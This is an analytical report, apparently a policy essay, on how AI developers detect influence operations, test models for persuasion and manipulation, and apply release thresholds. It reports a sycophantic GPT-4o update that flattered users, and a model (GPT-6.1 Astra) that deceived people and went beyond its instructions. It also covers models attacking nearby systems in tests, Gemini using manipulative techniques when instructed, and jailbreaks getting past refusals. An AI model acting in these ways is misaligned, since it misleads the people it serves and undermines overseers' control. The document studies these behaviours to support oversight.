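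Other operators switched companies or kept opening accounts. OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about an operator in Kenya who had returned to OpenAI's platform after earlier enforcement, and the tip led Anthropic to a Kenyan operation on Claude. In Bangladesh, one person used 29 Claude accounts, one after another, to produce fake news for rural supporters of the Awami League, a political party. Anthropic expects that person to try again and has built detection based on how the operation behaved.

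An operation can also carry on without the banned accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, whose website lists famous academics as experts. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The site kept publishing after the bans, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. The institute disputes press coverage of OpenAI's findings.

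The Chinese operators are probably the least vulnerable to bans. Meta linked their long-running Spamouflage campaign to Chinese law enforcement in 2023, and OpenAI exposed one of the campaign's websites in 2024. By late 2025, according to the ChatGPT user's reports, the teams were experimenting with downloadable Chinese models, which no developer can take away.

These cases show that bans do not reliably end an operation, but neither company publishes how often banned operators return. Accounts of individual cases probably make bans look less effective than they are, because a successful ban leaves little to report.

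### Who checks the companies' findings?

OpenAI and Anthropic choose which cases to publish, and only they can read the conversations. Their incentives conflict, because a low rating suggests that the company stopped an operation in time, while a high one makes its investigators' work look important.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns. One blamed AI data centers for higher electricity bills. Fake accounts connected to the other claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, which OpenAI says is false. OpenAI depends on data centers and was a target, so it had a commercial interest in portraying this criticism as foreign manipulation. The report is more credible because it acknowledges that the electricity campaign exploited real public concerns and gives the activity the lowest possible rating, but readers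 still have to trust OpenAI's account of who wrote the prompts.

Outside researchers have corrected an OpenAI assessment at least once. OpenAI originally rated the Stop News operation Category 3, largely because British websites appeared to have partnered with it. VIGINUM and other researchers found that the partnerships were probably fictional, and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add their content without the site owners' knowledge. OpenAI then lowered its rating to Category 2.

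Journalists and researchers have also confirmed parts of other cases. All Eyes on Wagner independently identified people involved in a Russian operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic, and reporters traced articles by the fake Iranian journalists. These findings are good evidence that the operations existed, but little evidence of how many others went unnoticed. Outsiders who discover a fake account usually cannot tell which company's model wrote its posts, so they cannot easily identify the cases that a particular developer missed.

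### What figures would settle the question?

The most useful figure would be the share of operations that a developer detects, which can be estimated from two independent searches. Suppose a developer finds 30 operations that use its model, and outside researchers find 20, six of which the developer also found. The developer caught 6 of the researchers' 20, or 30%. If it caught 30% of all operations, there were about 30 ÷ 0.3 = 100, and it missed about 70.

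This works only if the two searches are independent, so an operation that the developer found through a tip from the same researchers should not count as a match. Both groups may also find the careless operators and miss the careful ones, in which case the true total would be higher than 100. To make the comparison possible, a developer could search its records for text from every operation that outsiders expose, then publish how many had used its models and how many of those it had already banned.

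A developer could also hire testers to run mock operations and count how many its investigators catch. Testers may behave differently from a government's staff, but the developer would know how many operations there were to find.

Time to detection should be measured from the first forbidden request to the ban. Current reports usually give only part of this timeline, such as the date someone registered a website. Even a complete figure would cover only the operations that investigators caught, so readers would also need to know what share of all operations that was.

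A developer could report the return rate as the number of banned operators it found again within a year. A low number might mean that the operators had given up, become better at hiding, or moved to a competitor. Developers would get a more reliable figure by pooling their records, as OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan operator suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic already exchange some of the necessary information, but they have not published a combined count.

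## Can manipulation be measured well enough to trigger safeguards?

A developer that relies on enforcement can stop an influence operation only after finding it. Testing before release avoids this problem because the developer can measure how a model affects volunteers. Researchers can now measure fairly well how far one conversation shifts people's stated views. They know much less about whether manipulation or good arguments caused the shift, whether it changes what people do, and how large it would have to be to cause severe harm. A developer can use these tests to decide when to investigate further, but they aren't good enough for a single score to decide a release.

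### How did OpenAI test persuasion?

OpenAI no longer uses its old persuasion tests, but they show how it turned a score into a risk level. OpenAI (2024) described four of them in the system card for o1-preview and o1-mini, the safety report it published with those models.

The ChangeMyView evaluation used posts from a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their minds. OpenAI collected persuasive human replies and had its models write replies to the same kind of post. Human graders then scored each reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI used 3,000 of these scores to calculate how often a randomly chosen model reply would outscore a randomly chosen human one, and called the result the model's percentile.

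In a second test, people read two short political messages from different models and picked the more persuasive one. The other two tests were games in which GPT-4o played the victim. In MakeMePay, the tested model played a con artist trying to get money from someone who had just received $100. In MakeMeSay, it tried to make GPT-4o say a codeword, such as "crate", without GPT-4o guessing the word afterward.

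| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview without safeguards | o1-preview with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChangeMyView: percentile among human replies | 78 | 76 | 82 |
| Political messages: how often people preferred them to GPT-4o's | | 49% | 54% |
| MakeMePay: conversations that ended in a payment | 1% | 26% | 12% |
| MakeMeSay: games won | 26% | 50% | 49% |

OpenAI rated both o1 models Medium, reasoning that they wrote about as persuasively as people but did not outperform top human writers. For ChangeMyView, it defined clearly superhuman performance as anything above the 95th percentile. It set no such threshold for the other tests, so its staff had to judge what success against GPT-4o implied about the danger to people.

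Even the percentile is hard to interpret. If model and human scores both followed a bell curve with the same spread, a percentile of 82 would put the average model reply about 1.3 standard deviations above the average human reply. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. A percentile of 95 would require 2.3 standard deviations, so the gap between 82 and 95 was larger than it looks. But closing that gap would only have shown that a model could write more persuasive replies than Reddit users. The beta framework reserved High for a "country-wide change agent", and OpenAI did not estimate how such a person would score.

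The graders also judged how persuasive an argument seemed, not whether it changed their own minds. MakeMePay partly measured refusals. With safeguards, o1-mini's success rate fell from 14.8% to 0.7%, mainly because the model refused to act as a con artist. MakeMeSay largely avoided this problem because playing a word game doesn't violate any policy.

### What makes a model persuasive?

Newer experiments measure whether a model changes the views of the people it talks to. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025; later published in *Science*), tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompting made it up to 27% more persuasive. The paper concludes that these methods matter more than making models larger or tailoring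 arguments to the individual.

Those percentages are relative. If an ordinary model moved people by 6 points on a 100-point scale, a model that was 51% more persuasive would move them by about 9. A developer that tests only its standard model could therefore badly underestimate how persuasive someone else could make it. This matters especially for open-weight models. A useful persuasion test would have to include a version trained to persuade, much as OpenAI retrained gpt-oss for its biology and cybersecurity tests.

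The methods worked by getting models to find and use more information, but they also made the models less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims, and accuracy fell systematically where persuasiveness rose. A persuasion score alone would not distinguish a model that persuades people with true claims from one that uses false ones, so evaluators need to report accuracy too.

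A second large study, by Lin and colleagues in *Nature* (2025), tested AI persuasion on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the main result of the Lin study as effective persuasion through relevant facts and evidence. People would mostly call this legitimate persuasion, at least when the facts are true.

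These findings also bear on OpenAI's Model Spec, whose rule on political manipulation depends on targeting particular people or groups. If tailoring adds little, the rule restricts one of the weaker methods of persuasion and leaves a stronger one largely unrestricted, presenting everyone with a mass of information. The evidence on tailoring is mixed, however. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than generic ones, and suggest that the studies may disagree partly because they personalized messages differently.

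By June 2026, AI models had become more persuasive than skilled humans in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions.

This result removes much of the reasoning behind the old Medium ratings. In 2024, OpenAI could say that its models did not outperform top human writers. If persuasion were still in the framework, OpenAI would now have to decide whether beating champion debaters warrants a High rating. It might reasonably say no, because a national leader also has followers, a reputation and access to the media, which a debater can't use in an anonymous text chat. But the decision would be much closer than it was for o1-preview.

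### How many votes does a change in attitude move?

A 3-point shift on an attitude scale can change less than 3% of votes. Suppose a chatbot moves everyone who talks to it 3 points toward Candidate X, on a scale where 50 means undecided. Only people who started between 47 and 50 change sides. If they make up 4% of voters, and one voter in ten talks to the chatbot, Candidate X gains 0.4% of the vote.

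Even that estimate assumes the effect lasts until election day, people vote as they said they would, and the other side doesn't use a chatbot too. A gain of 0.4% could decide a very close election but wouldn't change the result of most. The share of voters who talk to the chatbot matters as much as how persuasive it is, and no test of the model alone can measure that share.

An experiment can get somewhat closer to real behavior by asking people to spend time or money. Google DeepMind built its manipulation study partly around such choices.

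### How did Google DeepMind test for manipulation?

Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, distinguish two harms of manipulation. An attempt to get around someone's ability to reason is harmful in itself, even if it fails. A successful attempt can also lead people to beliefs or choices that are bad for them. The researchers therefore measured both how often the model tried to manipulate people and how often people changed their minds or behavior.

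Researchers ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned about a third of them to read cards arguing for one side. The rest talked with the model for at least five exchanges while it pursued a hidden goal of moving their view in a set direction. They explicitly told the model to use manipulative techniques with half of this group. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or make things up.

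The studies covered public policy, finance and health. In the finance task, for example, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake part of a real bonus on their choice. In the policy task, they could sign a petition or donate some of their bonus to a nonprofit. The researchers had invented the funds and the nonprofits and told participants so afterward.

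The table gives the statistically significant differences. "Told to manipulate" refers to the group whose model had explicit instructions to do so.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing view became stronger | Both AI groups beat the cards | Both AI groups beat the cards; told to manipulate did best | The group without manipulation instructions did worse than the cards |
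| View changed sides | Both AI groups beat the cards | Both AI groups beat the cards | Only told to manipulate beat the cards |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | Both AI groups beat the cards | None | None |
| Committed money | None | Both AI groups beat the cards | None |

The model affected what people said they believed more consistently than what they did. The groups differed on all six belief measures but only two of the six behavior measures. A threshold based only on the belief measures would therefore overestimate the model's effect on behavior, at least in experiments like these.

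When explicitly instructed to manipulate, the model used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its responses in the policy studies, compared with 8.8% without those instructions. The most common techniques were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and attempts to turn people against a group. But the extra manipulation usually didn't change more minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, and attempts to turn people against a group with more. These are correlations, so the model may have used more manipulation because people were resisting it.

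Counting manipulative techniques is therefore a poor way to predict whether a model will succeed. Measuring success can't show that manipulation worked, because people may have changed their minds in response to honest arguments. Akbulut and colleagues call the measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason. To isolate manipulation, a study could add a group that talks to a model making the best honest case for the same position. The group whose model had no manipulation instructions is similar, but that model still had a hidden goal and sometimes used manipulative techniques.

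The comparison with cards also makes the results harder to interpret. In the health task, the cards were reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the model seemed weakest on health. If a developer triggered safeguards when the model beat the cards by a fixed margin, it would have to keep the cards fixed too. Otherwise, a change in their wording could set off the trigger or hide a problem.

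Results also varied by country. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India responded significantly differently from those in Britain or the United States. Helen King of Google DeepMind warns that the laboratory results may not predict real-world behavior. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (2026), King says the company plans to study audio, video and images next, and models that can carry out tasks on their own.

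### What does Google DeepMind's threshold require?

Google DeepMind introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation on September 22, 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion. Google DeepMind (2025) presented the threshold as one of the main changes in the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), dated April 17, 2026, still describes the threshold as exploratory and says it may change substantially.

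A model reaches the threshold if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts. These changes must also reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The definition doesn't quantify "substantially", so two informed people could disagree about whether the same experiment shows that a model has reached the threshold.

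The threshold's reference to interactions also leaves out much of what influence operations do. If an operator uses a model to write comments for several hundred fake voters, the people who read them never interact with the model. Akbulut and colleagues say that their study does not assess models as tools for producing such content. The threshold would better fit the MEK-linked network in which Claude held live conversations while imitating a real activist. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, political campaigns and covert operations reportedly now use AI for two-way conversations with voters. This gap may therefore matter less over time.

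Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the main one, intended to give warning if a model might cross the main threshold before the next full assessment. A model that reaches the alert threshold gets a closer examination and a response plan. The plan will usually include safeguards, but if Google DeepMind decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the main threshold, it may raise the alert threshold instead.

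If a model crosses the main threshold, Google DeepMind must develop safeguards and test how well they work. These may include refusal training, monitoring and action against accounts. It must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must accept it before the company releases the model externally. These deployment requirements don't stop Google DeepMind from developing the model further. The company also recommends a moderate level of protection against model theft, because manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society has ways to defend itself.

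In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower tier of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. The tier covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and risks from models that might escape human control, but it does not cover manipulation. Most known influence operations would probably do too little harm to count as severe, so a lower tier for manipulation would be more relevant to them than the existing threshold.

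### What did the Gemini tests find?

After announcing the threshold, Google DeepMind told Axios that it had developed new tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). It published results two months later in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). In the main test, 421 participants talked to a chatbot and 189 read cards, for a total of 610. Google DeepMind instructed the chatbot to persuade the participants it talked to and gave it manipulative techniques it could choose to use.

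Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both beat the cards on most measures, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. Google DeepMind concluded that the new model had not reached the threshold or come near the alert level. It didn't give a figure for the alert level alongside these results, so readers can't tell how close the model came. Outside testers also sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found few overtly harmful responses.

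All the participants in the main test lived in the United Kingdom, although people use Gemini in many countries. Akbulut and colleagues later found differences between India and the other two countries they studied, so a British result is weak evidence about how the model affects people elsewhere. The later studies partly corrected this, but they came out four months after the safety report.

Google DeepMind has since expanded its reporting on harmful manipulation. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about 15 pages on the subject, including a section on independent testing. The assessment against the manipulation threshold is longer than the equivalent assessment for either cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The report's chapter on testing safeguards covers those other risks but has no section on manipulation.

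### How many people does a test need?

A small test can easily miss a real difference between two models. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²

where s is the standard deviation of people's views and d is the smallest difference the test should detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d, which statisticians call its power.

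If people's views have a standard deviation of 25 on a 100-point scale, detecting a difference of 1 point takes about 9,800 people per group. Detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 1,100, because a difference three times as large requires one-ninth as many people. The last column of the table assumes that the developer repeats the test for three subject areas in three countries, as Google DeepMind did.

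| Difference to detect | People per group | Two groups | Nine separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9,800 | 19,600 | 176,000 |
| 3 points | 1,100 | 2,200 | 20,000 |
| 5 points | 390 | 780 | 7,000 |

A large developer could afford any of these. At $5 per participant, nine tests able to detect a 3-point difference would cost about $100,000, and nine able to detect a 1-point difference about $880,000. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 76,977 people, so the middle row is practical. The developer would need fewer participants if it asked for their views beforehand and adjusted for them. If views before and after correlate at 0.8, the required sample falls by 64%, from 9,800 per group to about 3,500.

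Google DeepMind's tests were smaller, averaging about 370 people per group across its nine studies. Under the same assumptions, that is enough to detect a difference of about 5 points. Even if 421 people talked to each of the two Gemini models in the 2025 safety report, the test would probably have missed an improvement of 3 points. These comparisons are rough, because Google DeepMind mainly counted how many people changed their views or took an action rather than comparing average scores. Still, finding no significant difference between the models is not strong evidence that they were equally persuasive.

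A trigger that requires a statistically significant increase gives developers less reason to run large tests, because small tests will rarely find such an increase. A better rule would set a maximum acceptable effect and require the developer to act unless the test can rule out a larger effect.

Suppose the limit is an effect of 5 points and the test measures an effect of 3. With 421 people in one group and 189 in the other, the margin of error is about 4.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be more than 7 and the developer would have to act. With 9,800 people per group, the margin is only 0.7 points, and the developer could rule out an effect above the limit. Larger tests would therefore help the developer as well as the public. Google DeepMind already applies a similar principle by adding safeguards when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold.

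The formula leaves open whether the limit should be 3, 5 or 10 points, which depends on how many people will talk to the model, what they will discuss, and how much harm follows from each changed mind. Someone has to estimate those quantities, and the experiments provide only part of the evidence.

### Should developers test the model or watch how people use it?

OpenAI argues that system-wide measures, such as monitoring and enforcement, suit these risks better than testing a model before release. The experiments partly support this view, because a model's effect varied by subject and country, and a chat with a paid participant does not reproduce an influence operation's accounts and audience.

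However, an investigator monitoring an account can see that it is holding hundreds of political conversations without knowing whether they changed anyone's mind. A randomized experiment is one of the few ways to find out, because it compares people who talked to the model with similar people who didn't. It can also give a result before the model has millions of users.

Even an imperfect test can give useful warning if the developer runs it the same way on each new model. A thermometer that always reads five degrees too high will still show that a patient's temperature is rising. Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini 3 Pro was more inclined to manipulate than its predecessor provided such a warning three months before Kowal and colleagues reported how readily the model would argue for harmful acts.

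A developer might mistake a low score for proof of safety. A test with volunteers could miss an effect on lonely or very young users, for example, or one that builds up over months. Developers therefore have good reason to keep monitoring after release, but the test is still worth running because the two methods miss different things and an experiment costs little compared with developing a frontier model.

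### Do thresholds for other risks have better evidence?

Thresholds for biology and cybersecurity also depend on indirect measurements. In its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind acknowledges that biological and chemical tests are often highly uncertain proxies for actual harm, particularly where success depends on practical laboratory skills. Its multiple-choice questions cover knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for an attack. It also used early results from a laboratory trial with novices, but that trial tested an older Gemini model.

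In cybersecurity, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which put it above the alert threshold. Experts counted two of these solutions even though the model had used an unintended shortcut. On a newer set of 13 more realistic attacks, it completed none from start to finish, so Google DeepMind concluded that it was still below the main threshold. The alert worked as intended, since the high score led to a harder test and then to a decision by experts.

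Google DeepMind has also changed how it measures biological risk. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Gemini 3 Pro did not, under a revised framework that the company describes as better calibrated to real-world harm. That may well be true, but the later result depends partly on where the company reset the threshold. According to the framework, assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

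In one respect, the evidence on manipulation is more direct than the evidence on biological risk, because Google DeepMind can observe a model changing people's minds. But the harm is harder to estimate. Experts can describe fairly clearly how many people might die if a novice made a dangerous pathogen, while nobody can yet say with similar confidence what happens when a model shifts the views of a million people by 3 points.

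OpenAI may have removed persuasion partly because of this difficulty, but Google DeepMind still set an exploratory threshold, tested models against it, and revised the tests as it learned more.

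## What does a check before release change in practice?

Capability thresholds and usage policies rely on much the same protections, but a check before release adds an obligation to show that those protections are good enough. Three decisions by OpenAI show how much this obligation can matter. OpenAI delayed and restricted a model with dangerous hacking abilities, released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people, contrary to the Model Spec, and cancelled a model that was too willing to deceive. The cancellation suggests that a capability threshold is not the only thing that can stop a release.

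### The same tools, with and without evidence

The table lists three shared tools and shows how OpenAI uses them against political manipulation, and what evidence about them OpenAI suggests it could collect for a model with High capability.

| Tool | Use against political manipulation | Possible evidence for a High model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The Model Spec's rule on targeted manipulation | How much effort testers need to get past the refusals, and how often jailbreaks turn up in real use |
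| Monitoring | Investigations of influence operations | What share of harmful requests the monitors catch, how many of their alarms are false, and how quickly staff respond |
| Limits on access | Bans after a violation | How well identity checks keep banned users from returning, and whether misuse appears as access widens |

The two approaches differ most on access. OpenAI bans an influence operation's accounts after finding them, but it can restrict the riskiest functions of a model rated High to people it has already vetted. Vetting everyone who wants help with a political speech would be absurd, but checking the identities of customers who generate political text in bulk might be a more reasonable version for persuasion.

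For every safeguard it relies on under the framework, OpenAI has to choose a way to measure the safeguard's effectiveness and a minimum result, which it calls an efficacy threshold. To use invented numbers, it might require that skilled testers fail to get past the model's refusals in 100 hours, or that staff stop 95% of simulated attackers within a day. The framework contains no such numbers, and OpenAI describes its list of measurements as illustrative, so its staff have to set the numbers themselves.

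Under this requirement, uncertainty about how well a safeguard works could delay the release of a model with High cyber capabilities while OpenAI ran more tests. By contrast, no release depends on what share of influence operations OpenAI catches. OpenAI has not estimated that share, and even if it were only 30%, the next model could still come out on schedule.

Each release may not require much extra work. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards, so most releases should need few new ones and little new testing.

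### What did the Critical threshold change for Astra?

OpenAI's treatment of Astra is the clearest example of a threshold affecting a release. In February 2026, OpenAI released its first model treated as High in cybersecurity, and it says it has strengthened its protections with each launch since. On August 6, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra.

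*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published the next day, describes the immediate consequences. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and planned to have government agencies and selected safety organizations test the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

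| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that Astra might be Critical and paused some of the work on it |
| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted a large training run that it had held back |
| September 1 | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
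| September 3 | Began a phased release |

To confirm the rating, OpenAI looked for evidence that Astra could attack well-protected systems without human guidance. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led studies, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

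These examples cover only a few programs, while one version of the Critical definition refers to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell short. Instead, it accepted the rating and the extra obligations. This is fairly good evidence that a company will sometimes apply its own threshold when doing so is burdensome. However, a Critical rating is also a way to advertise how powerful a model is. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI claimed at launch that Astra meaningfully approximated artificial general intelligence.

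The threshold did not cause every delay. The two-week training pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which would have called for tighter security under any framework. OpenAI did not say on September 1 when it would otherwise have released Astra, so outsiders can't calculate how much time the threshold added.

The limits on customers are easier to attribute to the threshold. The Critical finding gave OpenAI reason to restrict who could use Astra's hacking skills, while the Hugging Face break-in gave it little, since no malicious customer was involved. OpenAI first offered the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned wider access for defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. According to Semafor, OpenAI initially released the model as a whole only to businesses, to give them time to fix vulnerabilities. The model refuses a broader range of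 requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

OpenAI warned that the safeguards might mistakenly slow or stop legitimate customers' harmless work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI's announcement gave less evidence for the safeguards than for the capability. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests using jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI did not say what result would have been too low. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has separate filters and account monitoring to catch what refusals miss, so the chance of defeating the whole system should be much lower.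 A pass mark for the safeguards should apply to the chance of defeating the whole system.

### How did a sycophantic GPT-4o get through?

Nine days after OpenAI moved persuasion out of its threshold system, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o that broke another part of the Model Spec. The Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the update made the model try to please people at the expense of honest or sensible answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

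OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, it could see the model was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday, it started restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so the update reached 50 million people if even a tenth of them used it.

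Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behavior, had specialists talk to it, checked whether it would give dangerous help, and tried it on a small number of users. None of these tests specifically measured sycophancy. The behavior tests looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model, as people tend to when a model flatters them. Some of the specialists felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' favorable reactions and released the update.

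The cause would have been hard to find by reading the Model Spec or reviewing each training change separately. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behavior, as saying the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback. Only a test of the finished model could show how the changes worked together.

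The tests that could block a release mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had some tests for false statements and deception, but used them more to track progress than to decide whether to launch. The specialists therefore had no fixed standard to support their doubts, and OpenAI gave more weight to numbers that measured something else.

A capability threshold would not have solved this problem, because sycophancy is a tendency and requires no dangerous ability. A sycophancy test with a minimum passing score might have caught it, and OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process after the rollback.

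The episode also shows that correction after release can work well under favorable conditions. Anyone talking to the model could notice the flattery and complain. OpenAI recognized the problem within a weekend and could replace the model for everyone at once. Readers of a fake news article, however, usually don't know that a model helped write it, and the Iranian operation with the invented journalists placed articles for about 15 months.

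OpenAI promised to formally treat behavior problems as reasons to block a launch. Its examples were false statements, deception, unreliability and personality. Where it lacked a precise measurement, it would rely on indirect measurements or testers' judgment, even if user trials looked good. The promise did not mention political manipulation, though OpenAI could easily extend it to cover that.

### Did a behavior standard stop GPT-6.1 Astra?

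Seventeen months later, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behavior, confirming the decision on September 28, 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

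OpenAI probably gave up a lot by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. The cancellation shows that a developer can enforce a behavior standard as firmly as a capability threshold, as OpenAI had promised to do after the sycophancy episode.

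However, the capability threshold may have mattered too. GPT-6.1 Astra succeeded a model rated Critical and was very likely Critical itself. For Critical models, the Preparedness Framework calls for protection against the model's own harmful actions as well as against malicious users. OpenAI had also said that models with Astra's cyber capabilities needed to meet a very high standard of alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend). OpenAI might have tolerated the same amount of deception in a less dangerous model.

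GPT-6 Astra's good results gave little warning of its successor's problems. In one test, models could attack nearby systems instead of completing a difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack in 56% of the simulations, and GPT-6 Astra never did. On September 9, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in every setting. A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, objected more bluntly to basing broad claims about alignment on tests of everyday use. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6 Astra's successor less than three weeks after adding the caution.

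OpenAI has also moved some of this testing to an earlier stage, before a model is used inside the company. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra mentions an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) includes alignment testing among the steps for internal deployment.

None of this shows that OpenAI would hold back a model for helping with political manipulation. GPT-6.1 Astra deceived people and exceeded its instructions, but a model that writes propaganda for a covert operation may be honest with the operator and do what it was told. Such a model could pass every test for deception and unauthorized action while breaking the Model Spec's political rule.

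### How can a developer get around its own threshold?

OpenAI's managers can release a model against the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The GPT-4o release shows how this might happen. The people in charge had heard the specialists' doubts but found users' reactions more convincing.

The framework makes such a decision harder to hide from staff, because OpenAI promises to document the reports sent to the advisory group and the group's reasoning. Employees can request a summary, with limits for sensitive information. A manager can still make a bad decision, but overruling a written finding carries more personal risk than ignoring a feeling that something is slightly wrong with the model.

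A rival's release can also give OpenAI grounds to relax its requirements under the framework's marginal risk clause. If attackers can already get the same help from another company's model, strict safeguards at OpenAI may inconvenience legitimate customers without preventing much harm. Among other conditions, relaxing the requirements must not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk.

That condition leaves a lot of room for judgment. Suppose 1,000 attackers want a model's help, and 900 use a rival's model, whose safeguards stop half of them. The other 100 can use only OpenAI's model, perhaps because the rival has banned them. The table shows what happens if OpenAI weakens its safeguards but keeps them stronger than the rival's.

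| Share of attackers OpenAI stops | Successes with the rival's model | Successes with OpenAI's model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 450 | 1 | 451 |
| 60% | 450 | 40 | 490 |

The total rises by about 9%. OpenAI could call this a small change in overall risk, even though 40 times as many attackers would succeed with its own model. The framework doesn't specify which comparison matters more, or how large an increase counts as meaningful. The clause also ties OpenAI's minimum standard to that of its least careful rival, so another company's reckless release could weaken OpenAI's safeguards.

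OpenAI did not cite the clause when it announced Astra's safeguards. Competitive pressure may have been weaker than usual because, as Semafor pointed out, Anthropic had also restricted the release of its Mythos model. OpenAI now wants companies to agree on common limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's argument that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. A common threshold would reduce the need for a marginal risk clause, but the proposal leaves open where the threshold should be and how a developer would pass.

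OpenAI can also rewrite a threshold when a model gets close to it. It announced its latest revision on August 18, while it was still deciding whether Astra was Critical. Constantin reports that OpenAI thinks the framework no longer fits the systems it is building. So far the changes have added requirements, though the timing looks suspicious. A more worrying precedent is that OpenAI removed its persuasion threshold when its models were one level below High.

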